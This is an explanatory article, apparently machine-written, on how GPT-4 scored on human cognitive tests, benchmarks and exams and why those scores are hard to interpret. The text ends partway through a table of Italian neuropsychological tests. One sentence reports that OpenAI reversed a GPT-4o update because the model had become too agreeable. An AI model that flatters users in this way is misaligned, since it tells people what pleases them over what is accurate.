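# GPT-4 on human cognitive tests, and what the results mean for measuring frontier AI models

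## GPT-4, cognitive test batteries and the meaning of a score

OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, in March 2023. A cognitive test battery is a set of tests that a psychologist gives together to profile a person's abilities, such as vocabulary, memory and reasoning. Soon after GPT-4's release, researchers began giving it tests designed for people: intelligence scales, dementia screening tests, stories that test whether a reader can follow what a character believes, and laboratory tasks on reasoning and memory. It scored very well on some and badly on others, and researchers still disagree about what the scores mean.

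GPT-4 is no longer near the front of the field. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Anyone who gives a newer model a human test still has to work out, as with GPT-4, what the score means for something that isn't a person.

### How GPT-4 produces an answer

OpenAI built GPT-4 in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token in a document. A token is a short chunk of text, sometimes a whole word and often a piece of one. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). In the second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rated the model's outputs and OpenAI adjusted the model to produce more of what the raters preferred.

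OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the model did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after the second stage of training. Its skill at taking tests therefore seems to come mostly from predicting text. OpenAI withheld the details of that text, so outsiders can't simply look up whether a test is contaminated, meaning that some of its items were in the training data.

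A user questions the model by sending a prompt, which is text or, in later versions, text with images. Apart from what the model learned in training, everything that can influence its answer has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. The first GPT-4 had a window of about 8,000 tokens, with a 32,000-token variant. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023, had a window of 128,000 tokens, or more than 300 pages of text.

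People tend to improve when they retake a test, but GPT-4 does not learn from experience, so it shows no such practice effect when retested in a new conversation. Some tests, however, may not measure the same ability in GPT-4 as in people. When a psychologist reads out a list of digits and asks a person to repeat it, the test is whether the person can hold the digits in mind. In a typed version, the digits stay in GPT-4's context window while it answers.

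At each step the model's output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software then draws one token from that distribution. Temperature is the setting that controls the draw. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *s*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* its probability is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Suppose only two candidates exist, with raw scores of 2 and 1. The higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being picked at *T* = 1, 88% at *T* = 0.5 and 62% at *T* = 2. As *T* approaches zero, the software picks it every time. At ordinary temperatures, the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next (a run is one complete administration of a test in a fresh conversation). In November 2023 OpenAI added a "seed" setting for reproducible outputs, but promised consistency only "most of the time".

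Test scores also depend heavily on whether the model writes out its steps before it answers, which testers can request through chain-of-thought prompting. Each token the model writes goes back into the context window, so the written steps work like scratch paper. OpenAI used this method when it tested GPT-4 on GSM-8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, and the model scored 92%. Newer "reasoning" models write out steps without being asked because, as Keller and Eisenmann explain, developers train them to produce a sequence of reasoning tokens before they respond. A tester who allows written steps is therefore giving a different test from one who demands only the answer.

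### The versions that studies call GPT-4

Studies use the name "GPT-4" for several different systems. OpenAI released the original to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 14 March 2023, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Microsoft confirmed the same day that its Bing chatbot had been running an early version for five weeks, GeekWire reported. Developers had to wait for access to the API, which lets researchers send prompts from their own code. OpenAI opened it to all paying customers that July, according to *GPT-4 API general availability*.

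GPT-4V followed in September. OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) system card* (2023) describes it as GPT-4 with the ability to analyse images supplied by the user. Before then, ordinary ChatGPT users could not show the model a picture, so testers had to describe visual puzzles in words or leave them out. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is a separate model. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes it as a single network that handles text, images and audio, and matches GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code.

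| Version | Release | Left ChatGPT | Left the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chat (early GPT-4) | February 2023 | Microsoft product | Microsoft product |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 30 April 2025 | March 2023 snapshot: 26 March 2026. June 2023 snapshot: scheduled for 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4V | 25 September 2023 | No separate date | Preview: 6 December 2024 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | No separate date | January 2024 preview: 26 March 2026. April 2024 snapshot: scheduled for 23 October 2026 |
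| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 13 February 2026 | May 2024 snapshot: scheduled for 23 October 2026. August and November 2024 snapshots: due 14 January 2027 |

A snapshot is a dated, frozen copy of a model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* is the source for the API dates up to October 2026. It lists the first GPT-4 Turbo preview, from November 2023, under both the March and the October shutdown. By November 2026 OpenAI no longer listed the October group among its upcoming shutdowns, so it has very probably shut those models down. If so, nobody can repeat most 2023 studies on the same model through the ordinary API. Two GPT-4o snapshots will remain available for a few more weeks.

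OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days, and retired it in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Business, enterprise and education customers kept it in their custom chatbots until 3 April 2026 (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

It matters whether a study used the API or ChatGPT, because an API snapshot stays fixed while the model behind a name in ChatGPT can change from month to month. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list several updates to GPT-4o under the same name, including one from April 2025 that the company reversed within days because the model had become too agreeable. An update in January 2025 moved the cutoff of its training data from November 2023 to June 2024, so a test published between those dates could have entered the training data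 with that update. During 2023, ChatGPT subscribers could also switch on web browsing and a feature that runs computer code, and a score obtained with either one reflects the model and the tool together. "We tested GPT-4 in ChatGPT", with no date or settings, is therefore a fairly weak description of the system tested.

### How a human test gets its meaning

If a person solves 27 out of 40 puzzles, we can learn almost nothing from that score alone, because the puzzles might be easy or hard. Test developers give the score meaning in several steps, all of which involve people.

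Test developers first standardize how the test is given. Every examiner reads the same instructions, keeps to the same time limits, stops at the same point and marks by the same rules, so that differences in scores come from the people tested rather than the examiner. The developers then give the test to a large reference sample and use the resulting distribution of scores, called the norms, to convert a raw score into a rank. On many batteries, each subtest yields a scaled score from 1 to 19, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) of 3. Several subtests then combine into an index score, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

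Norms depend heavily on who is in the sample. Sartori and Orrù (2023), in *Language models and psychological sciences*, cite data on 2,450 healthy adults in which 80-year-olds scored on average 1.5 standard deviations below 50-year-olds across a wide range of tests, and add that education matters even more than age. A typical 80-year-old gets an index score of 100 when compared with other 80-year-olds, but the same answers would get about 100 − 1.5 × 15 = 77.5 when compared with 50-year-olds. GPT-4 has no age or schooling, so whoever scores it has to choose a comparison group, and that choice alone can change the result by more than 20 points.

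In 2023, many studies of language models did not choose a human comparison group. Neuropsychologists call a performance impaired when it falls more than two standard deviations below the mean of healthy people, which means an index score under 70 or a scaled score under 4. Sartori and Orrù complain that model studies rarely reported the human mean and left out the standard deviation, so evaluators with doctorates often judged a model "impaired" by intuition. People make more mistakes than such evaluators tend to expect. In one experiment Sartori and Orrù cite, about a fifth of people judged 400 to be "more even" than 798.

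Developers also have to show reliability, which is how far a score stays the same when someone repeats the test under equivalent conditions. They usually express it as a number *r* between 0 and 1, and from it they can calculate the typical error in a single index score:

standard error = 15 × √(1 − r)

With *r* = 0.95, a high value, the standard error is about 3.4 points and the 95% margin is roughly ±6.6 points. This margin, taken from the test manual, doesn't apply to GPT-4 because it describes people, whose scores vary with tiredness, mood and lucky guesses, while GPT-4's vary with sampling temperature and the wording of the prompt. A tester can only find the right margin for GPT-4 by running the model many times.

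Construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the ability it is named after, is harder to establish. Psychologists check that scores on a new memory test correlate with scores on older memory tests, that they correlate less closely with scores on other tests, such as vocabulary, and that they predict something outside the testing room. This evidence, again, comes from people, and it can fail to transfer to models. The typed digit list that taxes a person's memory, for example, may require little more than copying from a model. Keller and Eisenmann raise a similar doubt based on research on stories about false beliefs, where tests that are valid for people may not settle whether a model has the ability in question. For a test to be valid in this way for both, it must relate to the underlying ability in the same way in people and models, a condition statisticians call measurement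 invariance.

This literature often distinguishes between fluid and crystallised intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems, and in a typical test people choose the missing shape that completes a pattern in a grid. Crystallised intelligence is stored knowledge, such as vocabulary and general information. The distinction works reasonably well in people because few test-takers have seen the shape puzzles before. A language model has processed far more text than anyone could read, which should help it enormously with stored knowledge. But if a published puzzle and its solution were in the training data, a test of fluid intelligence may in effect have become a test of crystallised intelligence.

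### From an index score to a percentile

A percentile is the share of the reference group that scores below a given point. To get one from an index score, first work out how many standard deviations the score lies from the average:

z = (score − 100) / 15

Index scores follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, by design, so *z* can then be converted to a percentile. For a score of 136, *z* = (136 − 100) / 15 = 2.4, which corresponds to the 99.2nd percentile, so about one person in 120 scores higher. For 150, *z* = 3.33 and the percentile is 99.96, so about one person in 2,300 scores higher. For 50, *z* = −3.33, and only about 0.04% of people score lower.

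Scores of 136 and 150 are 14 points apart but differ by less than one percentile. In the middle of the scale, moving from 100 to 114 takes a person from the 50th percentile to the 82nd. A headline like "GPT-4 beats 99% of people" could therefore describe a very wide range of performance.

In a reference sample of 2,450, the size of the group above, we'd expect about one person to score over 150, so percentiles in that range depend much more on the assumed shape of the score distribution than on anyone's actual answers.

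Tests also have a ceiling, and a top score doesn't show how far above it someone's ability extends. GPT-4 got 5 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement biology exam for American high-school students. OpenAI plotted this as the 85th percentile, because 15% of students also get a 5. The model would have received the same mark whether it was level with the weakest of those students or far ahead of the best.

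A score at the floor of a test is just as uninformative as one at the ceiling, and arguably more so for a model. A very low score might mean that GPT-4 tried the items and failed, but it might equally mean that the model misread an image, refused to answer, or replied in a format the scoring rules didn't accept.

### From the tested ability to the untested one

Nobody gives a person an intelligence test to find out how good they are at intelligence tests. The score is useful because it supports guesses about things the examiner didn't test, and it does so because human abilities correlate. People who know many words tend also to do better than average on shape puzzles and mental arithmetic. (Psychologists summarise much of this overlap with a single statistical dimension, the general factor.)

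The more strongly two abilities correlate, the more useful a score on one is for predicting the other. If they correlate at *r*, someone with an index score of 136 on the first should score, on average, 100 + 36*r* on the second. That is 118 when *r* = 0.5, still well above average, and 100 when *r* = 0, which is what we would predict without knowing the first score.

Decades of data show how strongly people's scores on one cognitive test correlate (*r*) with their other abilities. Those data can't establish the correlation for GPT-4, because they come only from humans. Models develop skills through a quite different process, in which a skill may depend on how much relevant text the developer collected. Anyone who infers a strong untested ability from a model's high score on one test is assuming that the human correlation also holds for models, and needs to show that it does.

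GPT-4's exam results give some reason for caution. OpenAI reported a score of 169 out of 170 on the verbal section of the Graduate Record Examination, which is used for admission to graduate school. That is around the 99th percentile. On the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, GPT-4 scored 2 out of 5, between the 8th and 22nd percentiles. Different people take the two exams, so the percentiles aren't exactly comparable. Still, it is hard to imagine a human candidate with both results, and an examiner who had seen only the first would have expected a much higher score on the second.

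## Benchmark datasets and exams presented as cognitive tests

The quickest way to test GPT-4 in the spring of 2023 was to find questions that already had an answer key, paste them into ChatGPT and count the right answers. Chat interfaces let almost anyone do this, as *Running cognitive evaluations* (2023) points out, and papers applying psychological tests to AI multiplied. Some researchers took their questions from benchmarks, which are public question sets that developers use to compare models. OpenAI used school and professional exams. Benchmarks usually have no human norms, so a score is only the percentage of correct answers. Many exams have human score distributions, but how GPT-4 compares with people depends heavily on which distribution the tester picks.

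### Four datasets in ChatGPT Plus

Dhingra and colleagues posted the first results of *Mind meets machine* on 20 March 2023, six days after GPT-4's release. They used ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, and took questions from four public collections that they called "cognitive psychology datasets".

| Dataset | Task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday questions with five options | 83.2% |
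| SuperGLUE | A collection of language-understanding tasks | 91.2% |
| HANS | Deciding whether one sentence implies another | 100% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 82% in prealgebra, 35% in geometry |

A further figure of "around 84%" appears in the text, but it isn't clear which problems it refers to.

Of the four datasets, CommonsenseQA makes it easiest to compare GPT-4 with people. For *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) showed paid online workers a concept, such as a river, with three related places: a waterfall, a bridge and a valley. The workers had to write a question that only one of the three would answer. One question asks where along a river a person could fill an upright cup in dry weather (the waterfall). People got 88.9% of the questions right, and the best model of 2018 got 55.9%. GPT-4 was far ahead of the older model and about six points behind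 people. Ambiguous questions may explain some of that gap. Talmor and colleagues kept a question if at least one of two checkers chose the intended answer, so a few ambiguous ones probably got through.

In SuperGLUE's COPA task, the test-taker picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. In one item, the event is a person's body casting a shadow over the grass, and the possible causes are that the sun was rising or that someone had cut the grass. Dhingra and colleagues report no human score on SuperGLUE to compare with GPT-4's 91.2%.

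A typical MATH problem asks how many different pairs of marbles someone can choose from a red one, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones. The answer is seven, because there are six pairs of different colours and one pair of yellows. GPT-4's scores in prealgebra and geometry were 47 points apart, so a single score for "mathematics" would have left out most of the test's findings. The geometry score is also hard to interpret, because geometry problems often rely on a diagram and ChatGPT didn't yet accept images. GPT-4 may have lost some points for that reason.

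### The perfect score on HANS

The 100% on HANS is probably the weakest result in the paper, though it looks like the strongest. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS to detect when language models use shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This works for "The lawyer was advised by the actor", which implies "The actor advised the lawyer", but not for "The doctors visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctors".

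Half of the 30,000 pairs in HANS have the answer "entailment" (the first sentence implies the second) and half have the answer "non-entailment". McCoy and colleagues tested four models, which were nearly perfect on the first half and mostly scored under 10% on the second. Because the two halves are the same size, the overall score is a simple average:

overall accuracy = (accuracy on entailment + accuracy on non-entailment) / 2

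Dhingra and colleagues used only items whose answer was "non-entailment". A program that always printed "non-entailment" would score 100% on their set. On the full dataset, which is balanced between the two answers, it would score 50%, the same as random guessing. GPT-4's accuracy on the full dataset could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

The result is still informative, because the 2019 models failed on exactly this half, and GPT-4 was clearly not using the word-overlap shortcut on the items it saw. But Dhingra and colleagues would have needed the other half as a matched control to find out whether GPT-4 could tell the two kinds of pair apart, because a model that always answered "non-entailment" would get that half wrong. The risk that GPT-4 was repeating one answer is greater if the testers put many items into one conversation, because its earlier answers would then have been in its context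 window, and a long run of "non-entailment" may make another more likely.

Nobody can check this from the paper, which doesn't include the full prompts. It also leaves out how many items the researchers used and how they selected them, and they tested no people alongside the model. The number of items matters a lot for the CommonsenseQA comparison. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* randomly chosen items, the 95% margin is roughly

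±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 83.2%, the 95% margin of error is about ±7 percentage points with 100 items and ±2 with 1,000. GPT-4's six-point shortfall against people could easily be chance with 100 items, but would be hard to dismiss with 1,000.

### The commentary behind the choice of datasets

Dhingra and colleagues support their choice of datasets by citing a commentary in the journal PNAS, Shiffrin and Mitchell's *Probing the psychology of AI models* (2023). The commentary responds to Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, who had given psychology experiments to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. It is an odd source to cite in support of benchmark datasets, because Shiffrin and Mitchell warn that AI systems that match people on a benchmark have rarely turned out to perform at human level more broadly. They add that many popular benchmarks contain accidental patterns that let a system "be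 right for the wrong reasons", which is almost word for word the title of the HANS paper.

Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 a classic puzzle in which four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. GPT-3 correctly answered A and 7. When they listed the same cards in the order 4, 7, A, K, it answered A and K. A benchmark that included only the first version would have given GPT-3 full credit for the reasoning.

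### OpenAI's exam results

OpenAI's exams have two advantages over these datasets: most of them come with human percentiles, and OpenAI describes how it ran them. Besides the verbal and literature results described earlier, OpenAI reported these scores, among others, for GPT-4 with image input:

| Exam | Score | Percentile among human test-takers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (law) | 298 / 400 | about 90th |
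| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 | about 88th |
| SAT Math | 700 / 800 | about 89th |
| Graduate Record Examination, writing | 4 / 6 | about 54th |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 / 5 | 43rd to 59th |
| AMC 12 (mathematics contest) | 60 / 150 | 45th to 66th |
| AMC 10 (mathematics contest) | 30 / 150 | 6th to 12th |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | rating of 392 | below 5th |

Oddly, GPT-4 scored 30 on the AMC 10 and 60 on the AMC 12, although the AMC 10 is for younger students. The AMC 10 has 25 questions worth six points each, with five options per question, so blind guessing would also earn 30 points on average. When OpenAI withheld the images, the AMC 10 score rose to 36 and the AMC 12 score fell to 48. These changes amount to one question and two questions, so they could well be noise. OpenAI describes its AMC percentiles as extrapolated and uncertain.

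OpenAI's procedure also differed from what a human candidate goes through. For multiple-choice sections, the prompt contained worked answers to questions from a similar exam. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation for each new question, and OpenAI took the chosen letter from that. In most cases the testers adjusted their method on one exam and then ran a second exam once for the reported score. They ran each free-response question only once, and one or two hired graders marked the formal essays. The multiple-choice answers came from a snapshot dated 1 March 2023 and the free-response answers from an unfinished one dated 23 February, so some exam scores combine two versions of the model. (OpenAI also rescored each exam without the questions it had found in the training data, and reported the lower result.)

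GPT-4's exam scores are fair evidence that it could answer many kinds of exam question in early 2023. But GPT-4 was given worked examples with the questions, and people sitting the same exams are not, so its percentiles compare performances under different conditions.

### How the bar exam rank changed with the comparison group

The bar exam result drew the most attention. Most American states require candidates to pass this exam before they can practise law. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% of test-takers, in a test run for it by researchers from the legal technology company Casetext and Stanford's CodeX centre. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* says GPT-4 took the July 2022 exam, and gives its score as 297 rather than 298.

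Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out where the 90th percentile came from. OpenAI cited no source for it, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The figure does match an unofficial conversion based on the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Most people who sit the bar in February are there because they failed in July, and they score much lower than July candidates. Using the Illinois charts, Martínez puts the middle score at about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's rank falls as the comparison group gets stronger:

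| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | about 68th | about 86th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 79th | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 45th | about 69th | about 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 287.6, and the percentiles in the article imply a standard deviation of about 35. GPT-4's score then lies

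z = (298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.30

standard deviations above the mean, which is about the 62nd percentile. The usual pass mark is 270, and about 31% of first-time candidates fall below it. If GPT-4 beat 62% of all first-timers and 31% failed, then it beat (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or about 45%, of those who passed. The article's abstract gives this last figure as the 48th percentile, but that is the value its own conversion table lists for a score of 300.

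Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice section 50 times across ten combinations of prompt and temperature. GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly, nearly matching the 75.7% the original researchers reported. The multiple-choice score therefore replicated very well, although GPT-4's overall rank can change by 45 percentile points even when its answers stay the same.

The essay score is less secure. The original graders were lawyers, but they had no official marking guide or bar-exam training. They compared GPT-4's essays with published examples of good answers whose scores nobody knew. They also gave blinded samples to other lawyers, who awarded marks at least as high. Even with some error in the essay marks, GPT-4 very likely passed, since its total was 28 points above the usual threshold. The original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion about the percentile, according to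 VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

All four ranks are useful, but which one to use depends on what the reader wants to know. The bottom row is the most relevant for comparing GPT-4 with qualified lawyers, and the essays are the part of the exam closest to lawyers' work. "Top 10% of test-takers" was misleading because it left out that most of those test-takers had already failed the exam once.

### Informal probes before the release

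Bubeck and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft took a much looser approach in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had access to an early version of GPT-4 before its release and made up tasks they thought it was unlikely to have seen. They asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They also asked it to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

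New tasks like these make it harder for a model to succeed by recalling a published answer. But most of the probes had no fixed set of items, no scoring rule and no human comparison group, so readers mainly saw examples the researchers had chosen. The researchers acknowledged that their approach was informal. The examples show that GPT-4 could do some surprising things at least once, but not how often it would succeed on similar tasks.

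### What accuracy leaves open

A developer can estimate how many questions of a certain type GPT-4 will get right by testing it on a large, representative sample of them, but a high score doesn't show which ability produced the answers. In the data used to train their models, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 sentence pairs for which the word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer and 261 for which it gives the wrong one. A model that ignored word order and always answered "entailment" would therefore get 89% of these 2,419 pairs right, and a reader who saw only that score might well conclude that the model understood the sentences.

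The same doubt applies to people, at least in principle. In *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, Studdiford and Lupyan ask how anyone can tell whether a correct answer reflects understanding or a surface association. They questioned people and language models about everyday situations and found that the models were sometimes right for the wrong reason.

Agreement with an answer key isn't always a good measure of human-like thinking. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks on topics such as social reasoning, irony and morality. On average, people's responses matched the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark about telling supportive from unsupportive remarks, they matched 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants rated each option on a slider instead of picking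 one, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, a model that scored 100% on that benchmark would give answers that most people don't give.

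## GPT-4 against published norms on intelligence and clinical tests

Psychologists who give a patient a standard test don't need to recruit a comparison group, because they can use published norms from people the test's publisher has already tested. Some researchers gave GPT-4 the intelligence scales and neurological tests that clinics use and looked up its scores in these norms, so readers could see exactly which people it was compared with. But the people in the norm groups took their tests in a room with an examiner, where they listened to the questions, handled the materials and often worked against a clock. Researchers had to change the tests before a chatbot could take them, which made some tasks much easier and at least one probably harder.

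The psychologist Eka Roivainen reported in Scientific American in March 2023 that ChatGPT had a verbal IQ of 155 on an older edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. The model was probably GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor. Roivainen used only verbal subtests, so the score doesn't measure ability on puzzles made of shapes, which are a large part of the full scale.

### Turning the Wechsler scale into prompts

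The scale's fourth edition, the WAIS-IV, has four index scores: verbal comprehension, working memory (holding information in mind and rearranging it), perceptual reasoning (solving problems that use shapes and pictures) and processing speed. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave most of the test to ten models, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

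The team, from Google and the University of Washington, put the manual's instructions and example into the prompt and gave each item separately. For the verbal and working-memory subtests, the models received as text what an examiner would say aloud. The perceptual subtests paired a picture with a question, so only the six multimodal models took them.

The researchers cut some lines from the script, such as the rule that a person may ask to hear a problem only once more, because models tended to respond with a request for the repeat instead of an answer. They left in others, such as "Listen", and some models responded that they were listening or that a text-based assistant can't hear.

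The team dropped Block Design, in which a person rebuilds a pattern from real cubes, because a chatbot can't do that. They used the scale's substitute, Figure Weights, so they could still calculate a perceptual reasoning index. They also dropped all the processing-speed subtests, in which people scan or copy symbols as fast as they can. A full-scale IQ requires a processing-speed score, so this study doesn't give GPT-4 an IQ.

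One of two clinical psychologists marked each answer, and both looked at any unclear ones. They then converted the totals using the norms for people aged 25 to 29. These are the scaled scores on the eight subtests that count towards the indexes (people average 10, and the top score is 19):

| Subtest | What the test-taker does | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarities | Explains how two things, such as a cat and a dog, are alike | 14 | 15 |
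| Vocabulary | Defines words | 15 | 16 |
| Information | Answers general-knowledge questions | 19 | 19 |
| Digit Span | Repeats digits forwards, backwards and in numerical order | 19 | 19 |
| Arithmetic | Solves word problems without pen and paper | 19 | 19 |
| Matrix Reasoning | Picks the picture that completes a pattern | 1 | 1 |
| Visual Puzzles | Picks the pieces that make up a shape | 1 | 2 |
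| Figure Weights | Picks the shapes that balance a scale | 2 | 6 |

Combined into index scores, where people average 100, they look like this:

| Index | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 136 (99th percentile) | 141 (99.7th) |
| Working memory | 150 (above 99.9th) | 150 (above 99.9th) |
| Perceptual reasoning | 50 (below 0.1th) | 58 (0.3th) |

GPT-4 Turbo's verbal index is 86 points above its perceptual index. According to the norm tables, only 0.2% of people have a gap that large. The true figure is probably lower, because the study gives the same 0.2% for models with gaps of 64 and 89 points, which suggests that the tables stop well short of 86.

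Small differences between the verbal scores may not reflect differences in ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and generally weaker model, scored 143, seven points above GPT-4 Turbo and two above GPT-4o. Most of its lead came from Vocabulary, where it got the maximum of 19. This result contradicts the claim by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues that older model versions consistently performed worse. They report one score per subtest and no repeat runs, so GPT-3.5 Turbo may have defined words better, or the gap may have come from chance and marking.

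Every model scored at least four points higher on Information than on Similarities. The researchers think this suggests that models retrieve facts better than they reason about concepts. That seems plausible, although GPT-4 Turbo's score of 14 on Similarities is still better than about 91% of people's.

### Why the working-memory score is suspect

In the forward part of Digit Span, a person has to repeat a list of digits from memory, while GPT-4 could copy it from its context window. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that access to the full context gave the models an advantage on some tests.

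The lists also stop at nine digits, a length that 17.5% of people aged 25 to 29 reach. All ten models reached it too, so the test can't show the longest list any of them could repeat. Even the weakest, a small Google model called Gemini Nano, repeated nine digits, though it couldn't reverse a list of more than three and failed every item that mixed letters with numbers.

GPT-4 Turbo's forward score was at the 99.6th percentile, even though more than one in six young adults can repeat nine digits. This is because the score counts every list, not just the longest one, and people usually get a few wrong before they reach their longest. At the top of the human range, a higher score therefore mainly reflects fewer lapses of attention, which are rare in a system that copies text.

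Reversing or sorting the digits takes more than copying, and the scores varied a little more. GPT-4 Turbo managed seven digits backwards, which 18.5% of the norm group can do, and GPT-4o managed eight, which 7% can do. Both sorted nine digits into numerical order, which only 2.5% of the norm group can do. But the digits were still in the prompt, so the fair comparison would be with people who have the list printed in front of them, which the norms don't cover.

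Arithmetic has a similar problem. People have to work out the answers in their heads, while GPT-4 was prompted for the correct answer and was free to write out its steps. Written steps work like scratch paper for a model, so GPT-4 may have had an aid that people aren't allowed.

The score of 150 shows that GPT-4 could copy, reorder and calculate with short lists very accurately, but it is poor evidence that GPT-4 has exceptional working memory, as psychologists use the term.

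In a follow-up, *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) wrote new lists of up to 1,600 items for models. The longer lists deal with the ceiling effect, but the items still stay in the context window.

### Bad at reasoning or bad at seeing

The perceptual scores have the opposite problem. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Flash and Claude 3 Opus all received an index of 50, the lowest the scale gives, although Claude 3 Opus had lower subtest scores. GPT-4o scored eight points higher, mainly because of Figure Weights. The team describes these results as a profound inability to interpret and reason about visual information, but a test-taker could lack one of those abilities and not the other. Solving a matrix puzzle requires seeing the shapes correctly, working out the rule and then picking an answer, and the score doesn't show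 which step failed when a model gets it wrong.

Two results in the study suggest that the models had trouble with the images. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o both scored 1 on Picture Completion, an extra subtest in which people say what is missing from a picture, which takes little abstract reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo also scored 19 on Arithmetic but 2 on Figure Weights, which is also about quantities but shows them as coloured shapes on a scale. The arithmetic and scale problems differ in other ways too, however.

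A better check is to give the same problem in words and in pictures. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues did this in the 2026 follow-up with balance-scale puzzles built on identical equations. Successive generations of models improved much faster on the worded version than on the pictures.

*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests (2025)* examines vision more directly. In late 2024 the researchers gave GPT-4o and two rival models 51 visual tests, many of which clinicians use on patients with brain damage. They sent each picture in a separate request so that earlier answers couldn't affect later ones. They then compared the models with published norms or with 60 people they tested online.

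GPT-4o scored below the usual cut-off for impairment, two standard deviations below the mean, on 18 of the 50 tests to which the cut-off could be applied. If human scores follow a bell curve, a typical healthy person would score that low on about one test in 50.

GPT-4o failed mostly on tasks that people find trivial, such as comparing the lengths or angles of lines or making out overlapping shapes. The three models named ordinary objects as well as people did, or slightly better. So GPT-4o could often tell what was in a picture but was unreliable about where things were and how they lined up, and matrix puzzles depend on those details.

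This means the perceptual index is weak evidence about abstract reasoning, though it doesn't show that GPT-4o would have solved the puzzles if it had seen them clearly. The index is much better evidence that in 2024 these models couldn't solve puzzles presented as pictures.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suggest that closing the gap may take a specialised architecture for vision, but one of their results makes that less certain. Claude 3 Opus scored 1 on both Matrix Reasoning and Figure Weights. Its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 8 and 10 on those tests, close to the human average, though it still scored 1 on Picture Completion.

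### Italian tests of frontal-lobe function

People with frontal lobe damage often have trouble planning, holding back automatic responses and judging social situations. Clinicians have short tests for these problems. In *Challenging large language models’ “intelligence” with human tools*, Loconte, Orrù and colleagues (2024) gave a set of these tests in Italian to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The team included Sartori and Orrù, who had complained that model studies ignored human norms.

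The researchers chose tests that an examiner gives and a patient answers in words. For most tests, they used the original instructions unchanged and gave examples only where people also get them. They entered one item at a time in each chatbot's web page, marked the answers by the published rules and compared the totals with Italian norms. Where the rules adjust scores for age or schooling, they used the adjustment least favourable to the model.

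| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting absurd statements | Impaired | Normal | Impaired | Impaired |
| Estimating everyday quantities | Borderline | Normal | Low normal | Borderline |
| Explaining metaphors | Normal | Normal | Normal | Low normal |
| Explaining idioms | Normal | Normal | Normal | Impaired |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (of 20) | 16 | 19 | 18 | 13 |
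| Finding a word that links three others (of 122) | 21 | 49 | 44 | 4 |
| Sensible endings given where the task forbids them | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explaining characters' behaviour in stories | Impaired | Normal | Normal | Mildly impaired |
| Planning: Tower of London (of 36) | 7 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

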